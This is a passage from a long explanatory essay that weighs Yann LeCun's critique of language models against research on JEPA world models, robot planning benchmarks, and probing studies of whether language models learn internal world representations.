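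LeCun's argument is more convincing for long tasks with no such checker, such as planning a product launch, where the model has to notice its own mistakes. But people also make mistakes at each step of a long task, and they manage by reviewing their work and asking others to look at it. The formula alone gives no reason to think that language models can't do the same.

### The exception for mathematics and code

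By 2026 language models were solving famous problems, and LeCun had to explain how they could do so if they couldn't reason. He told Gamble that they work well for coding and mathematics because in those fields "the mere manipulation of symbols" is more or less "the substrate of reasoning". Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he took a similar position at the July conference, saying that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not get to real intelligence. French Tech Journal reports that in the same talk he called them "completely useless" for real signals, such as video or industrial sensor readings.

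This refines LeCun's original argument about tokens, since his 2022 paper already said that they work well for text, which comes in discrete units, and less well for video. But it is a retreat from his argument about reasoning. The paper attributed language models' limited reasoning to their lack of latent variables and search, which should have held them back in mathematics as much as anywhere. In slides for a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun (2024) still listed logical errors and limited reasoning among the faults of language models, with no exception for symbols, and wrote that "they can't plan their answer".

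The exception is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because mathematicians use discrete symbols but often write about continuous things, including the motion of fluids and the four-dimensional spaces in OpenAI's December result. IT之家 compares LeCun's view with that of Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that AI systems need to run embodied simulations to develop physical intuition before they derive formulas. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that its agents did this before they showed that the equations for fluid motion can break down.

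Contracts, briefing papers and business plans are sequences of discrete symbols, like mathematics. If that is why language models succeed at mathematics, they should eventually do well at these too, and LeCun will have conceded that they can do much of the cognitive work that general AI requires. He clearly doesn't mean to concede this, since he told Gamble that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday matters that need planning and a little common sense.

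The ease of checking answers is a better explanation for the difference. LeCun himself told Manyika that a computer can run a program or check a proof, but that most other answers need a human judge. This fits the gap that Kapoor and his co-authors describe between verifiable and open-ended tasks, and it would make LeCun's pessimism about everyday planning easier to defend. But the obstacle would then be the lack of a good way to score results, not a fault of tokens or text. LeCun's own design chooses actions by minimizing a cost function, so it would also need a way to score a business plan.

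## How learned world models work and what they have achieved

LeCun's alternative to language models was only a design when he proposed it in 2022. Researchers have since built several of its parts, including world models that can guide a robot arm to a cup. Most of these systems are small, plan only a short way ahead and need a picture of the goal.

### States, actions and transitions

A world model predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. The state, *s*, contains everything about the situation that affects what happens next. An action, *a*, is anything the agent can do. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state:

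p(next state | *s*, *a*)

In Push-T, a simulated task that many of the experiments use, a dot pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface towards a target position. The state is roughly the positions of the dot and block, plus the block's angle. An action is a small movement of the dot, and the transition function determines whether the block stays still, slides or turns.

Push-T's programmers wrote its transition function. Nobody could write one for a kitchen, so a robot has to learn one from recordings. The robot also never observes the full state, because its camera doesn't show what is behind the cupboard door. Zhu therefore distinguishes the true state of the environment from the network's latent representation of it.

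A network that chooses actions is called a policy, not a world model, and it often learns just one task. As Oh explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), an agent that learns the two separately can keep its world model when its goal changes. For example, an agent that switches from stacking cups to washing them can still use what it learned about how cups fall, because they fall the same way in both tasks.

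### How a JEPA learns

A JEPA learns the transition function in latent space. One of the simplest complete examples is LeWorldModel, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, published in March 2026. It has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours, using recorded images and the actions taken between them.

An encoder network turns the current image into a latent representation, *z*, which is a list of 192 numbers. The image itself has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, so the encoder keeps one number for every 784. A predictor network takes *z* and the action and outputs a guess, *ẑ*, at the latent representation of the next image. The encoder then processes the image that did come next, and the prediction loss is the squared distance between the guess and the result:

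L_pred = ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖²

Gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce this loss. Because the loss doesn't measure pixel error, the encoder can lower it by leaving out anything unpredictable, such as a flickering shadow, as LeCun intends. But it can also leave out everything else, which researchers call collapse. If the encoder outputs 192 zeros for every image, the predictor only has to output zeros too, and the loss is exactly 0. Language models don't have this problem, because the text determines the next token and the network can't change it to make prediction easier.

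LeWorldModel prevents collapse with a second term, called a regularizer:

L = L_pred + λ × SIGReg(*Z*)

Here *Z* is a batch of latent representations and λ, normally 0.1, sets the weight of the second term. SIGReg measures how far the batch is from a bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in every direction. Testing a cloud's shape in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the points onto 1,024 random lines and checks whether they follow a standard bell curve along each one. A theorem guarantees that a cloud that passes this test on every possible line has the right shape. A collapsed encoder fails the test badly because it puts all the points in one spot on every line. To get a low total loss, the encoder has to produce representations that are both varied and predictable.

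In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on Push-T with and without the SIGReg regularizer. They then tried to calculate the state of the block from the latent representation with a linear formula. The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the block's state when the model was trained with SIGReg, and none when it was trained without it.

Other JEPAs prevent collapse differently. PLDM, an earlier design, uses a loss with seven terms, and its six adjustable weights take a lot of work to tune. DINO-WM uses an encoder pretrained on about 124 million images and keeps it frozen, so the encoder can't collapse but also can't adapt to the task.

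Preventing complete collapse isn't always enough to make a world model useful for planning. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a task with several small objects, which move 24 to 50 times less than the block in Push-T. LeWorldModel's latent representation then loses the information a planner needs, because an image that hardly changes is easy to predict without it. The remedy is to add a network that infers which action came between two latent representations, so the encoder has to keep whatever the action changed. LeCun's principle of ignoring unpredictable detail therefore needs supplementing, since the predictable parts of a scene may not be the useful ones.

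### Planning by imagining

To use the trained model, someone gives it a picture of the goal. The system then plans as follows:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Sample a few hundred random sequences of actions.
3. Roll each sequence forward with the predictor, using each predicted representation as the input for the next prediction.
4. Score each sequence by the distance between its final predicted representation and that of the goal.
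5. Sample new sequences close to the best ones, and repeat steps 3 to 5 several times.
6. Carry out the first action of the resulting plan, take a new image and start again.

On Push-T, LeWorldModel samples 300 sequences of five steps, keeps the best 30 and repeats this up to 30 times. One plan can therefore involve 9,000 sequences and 45,000 predictions, but it takes less than a second because each representation is small. DINO-WM, which uses about 200 times as many tokens to represent an image, is up to 48 times slower. Unlike the usual procedure, LeWorldModel carries out all five steps before it plans again, which saves time but gives it fewer chances to correct a mistake.

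The distance to the goal is a very simple version of the cost module in LeCun's 2022 proposal. It works for goals that someone can photograph, such as a block in the right place. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable* extends this slightly by training a small network to turn a sentence describing the goal into a target representation. Neither method would help much with scoring a business plan.

### World models that generate pictures

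Dreamer and Genie belong to a different family, which generates observations. Dreamer, a series of reinforcement learning systems, also predicts in latent space, but a decoder has to reconstruct the image from the latent representation. This prevents collapse, since no decoder could recover different images from the same list of zeros. From LeCun's point of view, the disadvantage is that the representation has to include details that don't matter for the task.

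Dreamer trains a policy on sequences imagined by its world model, much as a pilot might train in a simulator, and the policy then acts without the world model. This makes each decision fast, but the policy needs a reward to learn from, whereas LeWorldModel can aim for a new goal image without further training. Maes and colleagues list the latest version, Dreamer 4, among models that have learned to simulate games such as Minecraft. Genie generates new environments that a user can explore.

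*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that OpenAI's video generator Sora started a debate about whether such systems are world models at all. LeCun objects that they invent plausible details instead of predicting a compact state. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a driving paper he co-wrote, calls it unclear whether realistic video generators capture physical laws well enough to help with planning. Another problem, as Zhihui Zhu's introduction to world models points out, is that any predictor without the agent's action as an input averages over whatever actions people took in the recordings, so it can't compare the consequences of two different actions.

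The point about actions doesn't apply to Dreamer or Genie, which take actions as input. The doubt about pixels is empirical, and the best evidence favours LeCun. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares encoders by freezing each one, training the same kind of predictor on top and using it to plan simulated robot tasks. With clear images, the planner succeeded in nearly every episode when it used either of the V-JEPA encoders, which learned by predicting latent representations of video. It failed in most episodes when it used an encoder that learned by reconstructing pixels. But the encoders also learned from different data, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

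### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

V-JEPA 2 is a much larger system, and its developers tested it on real robots. A team at Meta that included LeCun trained it in two stages (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025, *V-JEPA 2*). First, an encoder with about a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The team hid patches of each clip and trained the network to predict their latent representations from the visible parts. The team then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, including some failed attempts. The two stages follow LeCun's example of the teenage driver, who learns from a great deal of watching and then very little practice.

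Most internet video doesn't record what actions people took, so a model can learn from it only passively. The robot recordings had no rewards or task descriptions, but they included the arm's position in each frame, and the team used those positions to calculate the arm's actions.

The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, using one low-resolution camera. In three tests, it moved the gripper to within 4 centimetres of a position shown in a picture. Harder tests involved gripping, carrying and placing a cup or a box, with ten trials for each task. The system had a higher success rate across the tasks than either Octo, a policy that had learned by imitating over a million robot recordings, or Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. The team had adapted both to the same collection of robot data. The comparison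 with Cosmos is less informative than it looks, though, because this was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with it.

For picking up and placing an object, people also supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the arm gripping the object and one of the object near its destination. The system spent 4 steps on the first picture, 10 on the second and 4 on the final goal. It worked out how to move the arm at each stage, but people had already divided the task into stages. In LeCun's 2022 design, the configurator would make that division, but it is the module he couldn't explain how to train.

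Larger models and more data helped modestly. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised the encoder's average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 1.0 percentage point, and enlarging the model from 300 million to a billion parameters added another 1.5. Accuracy was already above 84 per cent, so there wasn't much room to improve. Nobody has yet established a formula like Hoffmann's that predicts how well a world model plans as it grows.

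### From LeWorldModel to LeWAM

LeWorldModel's results all come from simulation. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other systems on Push-T and on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The table gives their success rates. GCBC, in the last row, is a policy trained to imitate recorded actions and has no world model.

| | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 72% |
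| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| GCBC | 75% | 84% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, so LeWorldModel's lead over DINO-WM on Push-T is a single trial. On the cube task, plain imitation did better than LeWorldModel. The goals were also close to the starting points. On Push-T, each goal was the state 25 actions after the starting point in the same recording, and a complete recording averages 196 actions.

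LeWorldModel starts its search with random actions, which is a weakness because very few random sequences will hang up a tool. LeWAM, published in October 2026, trains a policy together with the world model, using the same encoder for both. The policy proposes action sequences that resemble the recorded ones, and the world model predicts where they lead. Gradient descent then adjusts the actions to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. This is close to the planning method LeCun described in 2022, although he didn't co-write LeWAM.

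In simulation, average success on tasks that involve a lot of contact between objects rose from 28.6 per cent with earlier JEPAs to 89.7 per cent with LeWAM. On one of these tasks, Transport, it rose from 2.8 to 83.3 per cent. When the goal was 100 actions away instead of 25, LeWAM raised average success on four tasks from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent, but still failed more than half the time. It also produced plans about 32 times as fast as LeWorldModel.

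But the world model accounts for only part of LeWAM's success. On four tasks, the policy succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time without planning, so much of the success evidently comes from learning to predict recorded actions. Planning raised the success rate on Push-T by 14.7 percentage points.

The results on physical robots were also more modest. Fu and colleagues gave each system 30 attempts at each of three tasks:

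| | Pick up and place a T | Push-T | Stack tape | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 19 | 16 | 0 | 35 |
| LeWAM with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder | 15 | 12 | 5 | 32 |
| LeWAM | 16 | 8 | 6 | 30 |
| π0.5 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 26 |

Diffusion Policy learns by imitation, and π0.5 is a much larger policy that also takes instructions in language. With only 17 million parameters, LeWAM performed respectably. However, it used only its policy on the physical robots, so these trials didn't test planning with the world model. LeWAM also needs separate training for each task and each type of robot, and it has not yet been tested on unfamiliar objects or camera positions. The experiment shows little of the transfer between tasks that makes world models attractive in theory.

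### Why distant goals are difficult

Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons as LeWorldModel's first limitation. An obvious explanation is that small prediction errors build up, as LeCun argues they do in language models. A JEPA planner also feeds its own predictions back in as input, and it can't check them against real outcomes until it acts.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found that planning gets worse as targets get farther away, and that prediction errors aren't the main cause. They built predictors on five frozen encoders, including V-JEPA 2, and had each predict five steps ahead. The models reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only for targets 5 to 10 steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't extend this range. When they replaced the learned model with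 the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, success still fell from 92 per cent for targets 5 steps away to 41 per cent for targets 20 steps away. The learned model succeeded 40 per cent of the time at 20 steps.

The fault lies in scoring plans by their distance to the goal. This works if every good action brings the system closer, but a robot may have to move its gripper away from the target to get into position. Similarly, someone who tries to leave a room by always reducing their distance to the street will end up against a wall instead of walking to the door. If a plan stops far short of the goal, its score won't reflect the benefit of the detour.

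Planning works better when the model predicts further ahead, but this takes more computation. For distant goals, planning once with five predicted steps succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes, and planning again after each new observation raised this to 30 per cent. Predicting all the way to the goal raised it to 47 per cent. Using intermediate goals from an expert's demonstration worked best, at 76 per cent. Alrasheed and colleagues also used a world model to choose among eight actions proposed by a robot policy built on a vision-language model, raising its success rate from 65 to 77 per cent. World models may prove most useful when combined with the systems LeCun wants to replace.

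The results support LeCun's view that long tasks need planning at several levels, with distant goals broken into nearer ones. However, an expert had to supply the nearer goals here.

### A different background colour

The comparison in *stable-worldmodel*, published in May 2026 with LeCun as a co-author, also tested less familiar situations. LeWorldModel succeeded 94 per cent of the time on Push-T when the starting points and goals came from recordings of an expert, like those in the training data. Its success rate fell to 50.8 per cent when they came from recordings of random movement, and to 6 per cent when the background colour was changed as well. PLDM had the same two results. DINO-WM scored 20 per cent on the random recordings and 10 per cent with the new background, even though its encoder had learned from a huge variety of images.

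LeWorldModel performed better with green backgrounds than with most other colours, probably because the target in Push-T is green. Maes and colleagues suspect that it relied on particular colour contrasts rather than the geometry of the task. This is a serious problem for a method whose main claimed advantage is ignoring irrelevant detail.

Other evidence had looked more encouraging. LeWorldModel's prediction error, the gap between what it predicted and what happened, rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place. A change in an object's colour had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant, so the model seemed to have learned that objects don't teleport. But a planner also needs accurate distances to the goal, and the unfamiliar colours apparently disturbed those. Prediction error was also a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed, since it was often similar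 in successful and failed plans.

*Latent Video Prediction*, also from May, suggests that some of the brittleness comes from training on a single environment. When images were corrupted or had missing areas, its planner succeeded in 83 of 180 episodes using an encoder from V-JEPA 2.1, an improved version of V-JEPA 2, compared with 12 and 1 using two encoders trained with other objectives. On a task missing from the predictor's training data, the V-JEPA encoders kept about nine-tenths of their usual success. Learning from a million hours of video evidently helps, but the planner still failed in more than half of the episodes with damaged images.

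Another approach is to keep learning during the task. *AdaJEPA* (2026) compares its model's predictions with what the robot then observed and updates the model before planning again. In one test, the researchers changed the dot in Push-T from blue to red, and the updates reduced prediction error and improved planning. *Stuck in Place* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and stores recent errors in a memory to correct later predictions in similar situations. AdaJEPA's method is a small example of continual weight updates, which the narrow thesis, as dated here, doesn't allow in language models.

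### AMI Labs

LeCun now pursues this programme at AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta. It has raised about $1 billion, according to aiscroll's profile of him. That is a lot for a company built around a research idea, but far less than the hundreds of billions he says the industry has bet on language models.

*AD-E2E-JEPA*, by researchers at New York University and AMI Labs, came out in September 2026 with its source code. It applies a JEPA to driving, the skill LeCun uses to show how far machines are behind teenagers. The system takes an image of the road from a front camera, predicts the result of following each of several thousand possible paths, and picks the one whose predicted view best matches a goal image. With 8,192 candidate paths and goals about 20 metres away, it ended up 2.8 metres from the right place on average. A version with 256 candidates missed by 4.0 metres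 but took only 0.8 seconds, about 100 times faster than comparably accurate JEPAs.

The goal image was the view the car's camera recorded a few moments later. This is a sensible way to test the world model separately from the rest of driving, but a car on the road wouldn't have that image when planning. The planner also has no explicit safety objective. It scored 86.5 on a standard driving benchmark without the main safety penalties and 72.9 with them. A system trained to imitate human drivers, using part of the same pretrained network, scored 85.4 with the penalties.

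Zhu and colleagues trained the basic version on a single graphics processor in 20 hours. Work on this scale doesn't need $1 billion, and it gives outsiders little idea of what AMI Labs could do with much larger models or whether it is training any. The company's published research is a reason to take the method seriously, but not yet to be confident that it will scale.

### What success would mean for the broad thesis

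All the world models described here are neural networks trained by gradient descent, and the broad thesis allows such networks to be combined with search for planning. So if a descendant of V-JEPA 2 became general AI, the broad thesis would be true.

The successes so far are modest evidence for the broad thesis, because they show that gradient descent can extract usable knowledge of physical cause and effect from video. They are much weaker evidence against the narrow thesis, because most of them involve moving objects, which general AI as defined here doesn't require. To strengthen the case against the narrow thesis, LeCun would need a world model that can plan something a language model can't, such as a long project without a photograph of the intended result.

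The failures of world models also count as evidence about deep learning, because a network that can't push a block after the background changes colour is as much a product of deep learning as a chatbot that gets a riddle wrong. If larger models and more varied video don't fix that brittleness, the broad thesis will lose support as well, and LeCun won't be able to attribute the failures to training on text.

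## Whether language models already learn models of the world

A JEPA learns to predict how a situation will change, while a language model learns to predict text. But text describes situations, and a network might predict text better by keeping track of them. If language models already do this, they differ less from world models than LeCun claims, and one of the main arguments against the narrow thesis is much weaker.

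### Reading a board from a list of moves

In the game of Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token was the name of a square, such as E3, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. It still learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when they left out every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games.

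Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs, which the list of moves doesn't include. To test whether Othello-GPT represents these colours, Li and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that take as input another network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it runs. Othello-GPT computes 512 activations per move in each of its eight layers. The researchers recorded them for many positions and trained the probe to predict from them whether each square was black, white or empty. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations must contain information about the board.

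The simplest kind, a linear probe, only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and it got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got just 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent when it read an untrained network. The extra layer might be working out part of the board itself instead of reading it from the network, but later research removed most of that doubt. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can read the board if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

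A network could also represent the board without ever using that representation, so Li and colleagues edited it. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one white disc as black, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Training on tokens can therefore produce an internal state that tracks the world the tokens describe and affects the network's predictions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) got similar results when they trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on the game. But Othello is a very small world, and the moves completely determine the state of the board.

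### The taxi that couldn't take a detour

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built a harder test from the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan. They generated routes between these points and wrote each as an origin, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or south-west. They then trained transformers to predict the next direction, one on the shortest routes and another on random walks through the same streets. Given new pairs of points, both produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time.

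The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a forced turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
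| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes used for training average about 41 tokens, so a 1 per cent chance of a forced turn at each step would affect about a third of routes. About a third failed, so a single forced turn was apparently enough to ruin most of the affected routes. The random-walks model was much more robust, but its success rate fell to 51 per cent when each forced turn was the legal one it had rated least likely. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by its routes, the result had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

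A model can predict nearly every turn correctly without a coherent map because many different situations allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, where a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Similarly, many street corners allow the same turns, so a model that confuses two of them can predict a legal turn at first and go wrong only several blocks later.

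A better test compares longer continuations. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-routes model scored 0.10 on this test and the random-walks model scored 0.50. Language models had the same weakness. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that Vafa and colleagues gave it, but scored only 0.21 when they checked whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

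### A good map and a lost driver

For two years, the taxi study was among the best evidence that next-token prediction doesn't produce world models. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the activations of the random-walks model and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. They could also change the taxi's location on this map by editing the activations. In a test with 200 scenes, the model then chose the correct turn for the new location 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when the edit used random intersections.

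They attribute the failures to the model losing track of the taxi's location. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the representations overlap. The signal for the true location is normally strong enough to stand out, but it weakens when the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination. Detours often create this situation, which hardly ever occurs in the training data. The representation of a wrong intersection can then become the most active one and lead to an illegal turn.

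The test with two routes to the same corner was misleading for a similar reason. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including 94 that failed the test, the model had located both routes at the correct corner. The errors came later, as the routes continued. Artificially strengthening the signal for the true location raised success on detours from 63 to 72 per cent. This is only a partial repair, but a model that loses track of its location is more promising to fix than one that has no map.

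The shortest-routes model can't be defended in the same way. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7 per cent of its intersections, and the model never completed a route with detours.

### What the training data leave out

Van Duijn and colleagues reconcile the Othello and taxi results by how much of the world the training data cover. Random games and random walks reach strange positions and back streets, so a network must learn the real structure to predict them, while experts and sensible drivers visit only a small part of what is possible. The Othello results fit this explanation, since a network trained on championship games predicted illegal moves 5 per cent of the time and failed immediately when Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves.

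Most human writing is more like the championship games. People describe what they find worth describing, so a language model may end up with many partial maps that don't quite agree. This is a better version of LeCun's claim that text leaves out much of common sense, because it predicts that models should fail in situations that are possible but that people rarely write about. Reinforcement learning is a possible remedy within the narrow thesis, because agents trained this way make mistakes and have to recover from them, which exposes them to some of the situations that finished documents omit. It is unclear whether this is enough outside software.

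In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed from one dataset to another.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to tokens. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together in space, and it did so only roughly. When the researchers gave a transformer continuous coordinates instead and added some noise during training, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces. This supports LeCun's view that tokens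 are poorly suited to continuous signals, though the improved model was still a transformer. The researchers also knew in advance that a planet's next position depends only on its recent ones, and scientists studying something new wouldn't have that hint.

### Family trees in real language models

Othello-GPT and the taxi models each learned a single domain. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studied 11 general-purpose models with 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Given that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, the larger models could infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother. They could do the same with random three-letter names, so they weren't relying on familiar ones.

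Qin and colleagues then replaced the activations for "Beth" with those for "Eve" from another prompt, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The models answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place in the first family, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. If they had stored the relationship as a fact about Eve, they should have answered that her mother was Daisy. The models evidently represent the family's structure separately from the names and attach the names to it.

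Language models store that structure mainly as links between pairs, such as mother and daughter, and combine the links when a question requires it, much as a driver without a map could plan a route from a list of which streets connect. This is enough for a lot of reasoning, but longer chains of links leave more room for error. A model may also fail to use what it has represented. According to *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), a few worked examples in the prompt can help.

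### Language models as simulators

A more direct test is to ask a language model what an action will do. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used environments in which a program describes a situation in words, an agent types an action, and the program describes the result. The language model had to predict the description of the result exactly. The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model given three examples, with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model they trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions.

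| Environment | Claude, three examples | Qwen, after training | Success that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77% | 99.9% | 96% |
| Science experiments | 73% | 98.6% | 91% |
| Text adventures | 49% | 71% | 92% |
| Online shopping | 57% | 79% | 67% |

For the last column, agents acted inside the trained model's simulation, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. The column gives the agents' average success rate in the replay as a percentage of their success rate when they acted in the real environment directly. In the first three environments, small errors evidently didn't build up enough to ruin most plans. Shopping was harder because search results vary so much.

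The Qwen Team has since extended the idea to the software that agents use for work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven areas, including command lines, web browsers and Android phones. For instance, a model reads a Python script and predicts that it will run out of memory and what the error message will be. The team also trained other agents using the models as a simulator. These agents improved more than they did with training in real environments alone, partly because the team can make the simulator produce rare difficulties.

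These results contradict LeCun's claim that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of actions. They also show that a model often needs training on actions and their results before it predicts them reliably. The environments are all represented as text, and even for phones and browsers, the model receives a written description of the screen instead of its pixels.

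### Is a language model a world model by definition?

Paul Dubois goes further. In an opinion paper from June 2026, Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that language models are a restricted kind of world model. He fills in the three parts of a world model as follows:

- The state is the sequence of tokens so far.
- The action is the choice of the next token.
- The transition adds that token to the end of the sequence.

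Every language model fits this description, but many world models don't, because their states can be continuous and their actions can be robot arm movements. Dubois concludes that world models generalize language models rather than replace them.

The formal claim is correct, but it has no bearing on whether the model has physical knowledge. Suppose the text so far is "She dropped the glass and it", and the next token is "shattered". The transition function only adds the word, and it would add "sang" in the same way. Whatever the model has learned about glass is in the probabilities it gives to the two words, and in Dubois's scheme those belong to the policy, which chooses actions. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that all the content is in the policy. But then the program that plays Connect-4 at random, with no information about the board, is also a world model by his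 definition.

A more informative description includes the action in the text. If the earlier text describes a situation and a person's action, the tokens that follow describe the result, and predicting them requires knowledge of the world. Zhu observes that the same next-token objective can train a model to choose actions, predict their results or infer which action caused a change, depending on what comes first in the text. The simulators work this way. Their predictions can be wrong, unlike the output of Dubois's transition function, so they can provide evidence that a model has learned something.

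Dubois's better argument is that LeCun confuses the form of a model's inputs and outputs with what it represents internally. Othello-GPT reads and writes the names of squares, but its activations encode the state of the board. This is a good reply to the claim that a system that outputs tokens can't represent states. The argument rests on the experiments, though, and would be just as strong without the formal definition.

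### From next-token to next-latent prediction

Dubois also describes a spectrum of training objectives that starts with predicting the next token, moves through predicting several tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, and the network's own next latent state, and ends with a JEPA.

Next-latent prediction is the most interesting of the intermediate steps. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so nothing forces it to keep a compact summary of the situation. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network that takes the current latent state and the next token and predicts the latent state that follows. Leaving out a term that keeps the predicted states consistent with the model's token probabilities, the loss is

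L = L_token + λ × L_latent

The first term is the usual next-token loss, and the second measures the error in the predicted latent state. The next-token loss also helps prevent collapse, much as the decoder does in Dreamer. Teoh and colleagues prove that if training achieved both objectives perfectly, each latent state would contain everything in the earlier text that helps predict the rest.

On the random-walks taxi data, with a 75 per cent chance of a forced turn, next-latent prediction raised the share of valid routes from 85 to 95 per cent. Predicting eight tokens at once did equally well on detours, but next-latent prediction scored higher on the test with two routes to the same corner. In ordinary language models with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks only from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent, and next-token prediction became slightly worse. Teoh and colleagues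 suggest that larger models might gain more, but they haven't shown it.

All the steps before the last can use the same text. They change how a network learns from that text but can't add information the text lacks. They should therefore seem promising to someone who thinks language models fail because they are bad at storing what they read, but they do little to answer LeCun's objection that text leaves out too much.

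### The gap before the last step

Dubois thinks the hard step is from next-latent prediction to JEPA. A JEPA that plans has to learn from records of what a system observed, what it did and what it observed next. He estimates that about 10⁹ such samples exist, compared with about 10¹³ tokens of text on the internet. This 10,000-fold difference makes his path look much less continuous than he claims.

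He gives no source for the smaller figure, and a sample isn't equivalent to a token, because one pair of images can contain far more information than a fragment of a word. V-JEPA 2 also suggests that a system may not need many samples with actions. After learning from internet video, V-JEPA 2 used less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which is under 7 million frames even at 30 frames a second. The resulting skills were limited, but the recordings amounted to less than a hundredth of the data that Dubois thinks is available.

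The gap also depends on the kind of work. Recording a robot's actions requires a robot, whereas a computer can easily log every command and its result, which is how the Qwen Team could collect millions of interactions. Data on actions are therefore scarcest for physical skills, which general AI as defined here doesn't require. But much office work has consequences that no computer logs, such as how a client reacts to a proposal, and a JEPA would have as little data on those as a language model would.

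## Other critics who keep neural networks but would change how they learn

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward Is Enough", want machines to learn nearly everything by trying things and observing the results. For example, no computer logs how most clients react to a proposal, but an AI system could find out by making proposals. Several other critics also think that today's language models lack something important, but they disagree about what it is.

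| Critic | What today's models lack | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| David Silver and Richard Sutton | Data from their own actions | Learn from experience instead of human text |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | The ability to keep learning on the job | Update the model as it works |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | People's ability to learn a lot from few examples | A new way of training, so far secret |
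| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Several abilities, including continual learning | One or two breakthroughs on top of scaling |
| Steven Byrnes, AI safety researcher | The learning algorithm of the human brain | A different algorithm that nobody has found yet |

A critic may be right that today's language models lack something general AI needs, but those models could still develop into general AI if developers can add the missing part.

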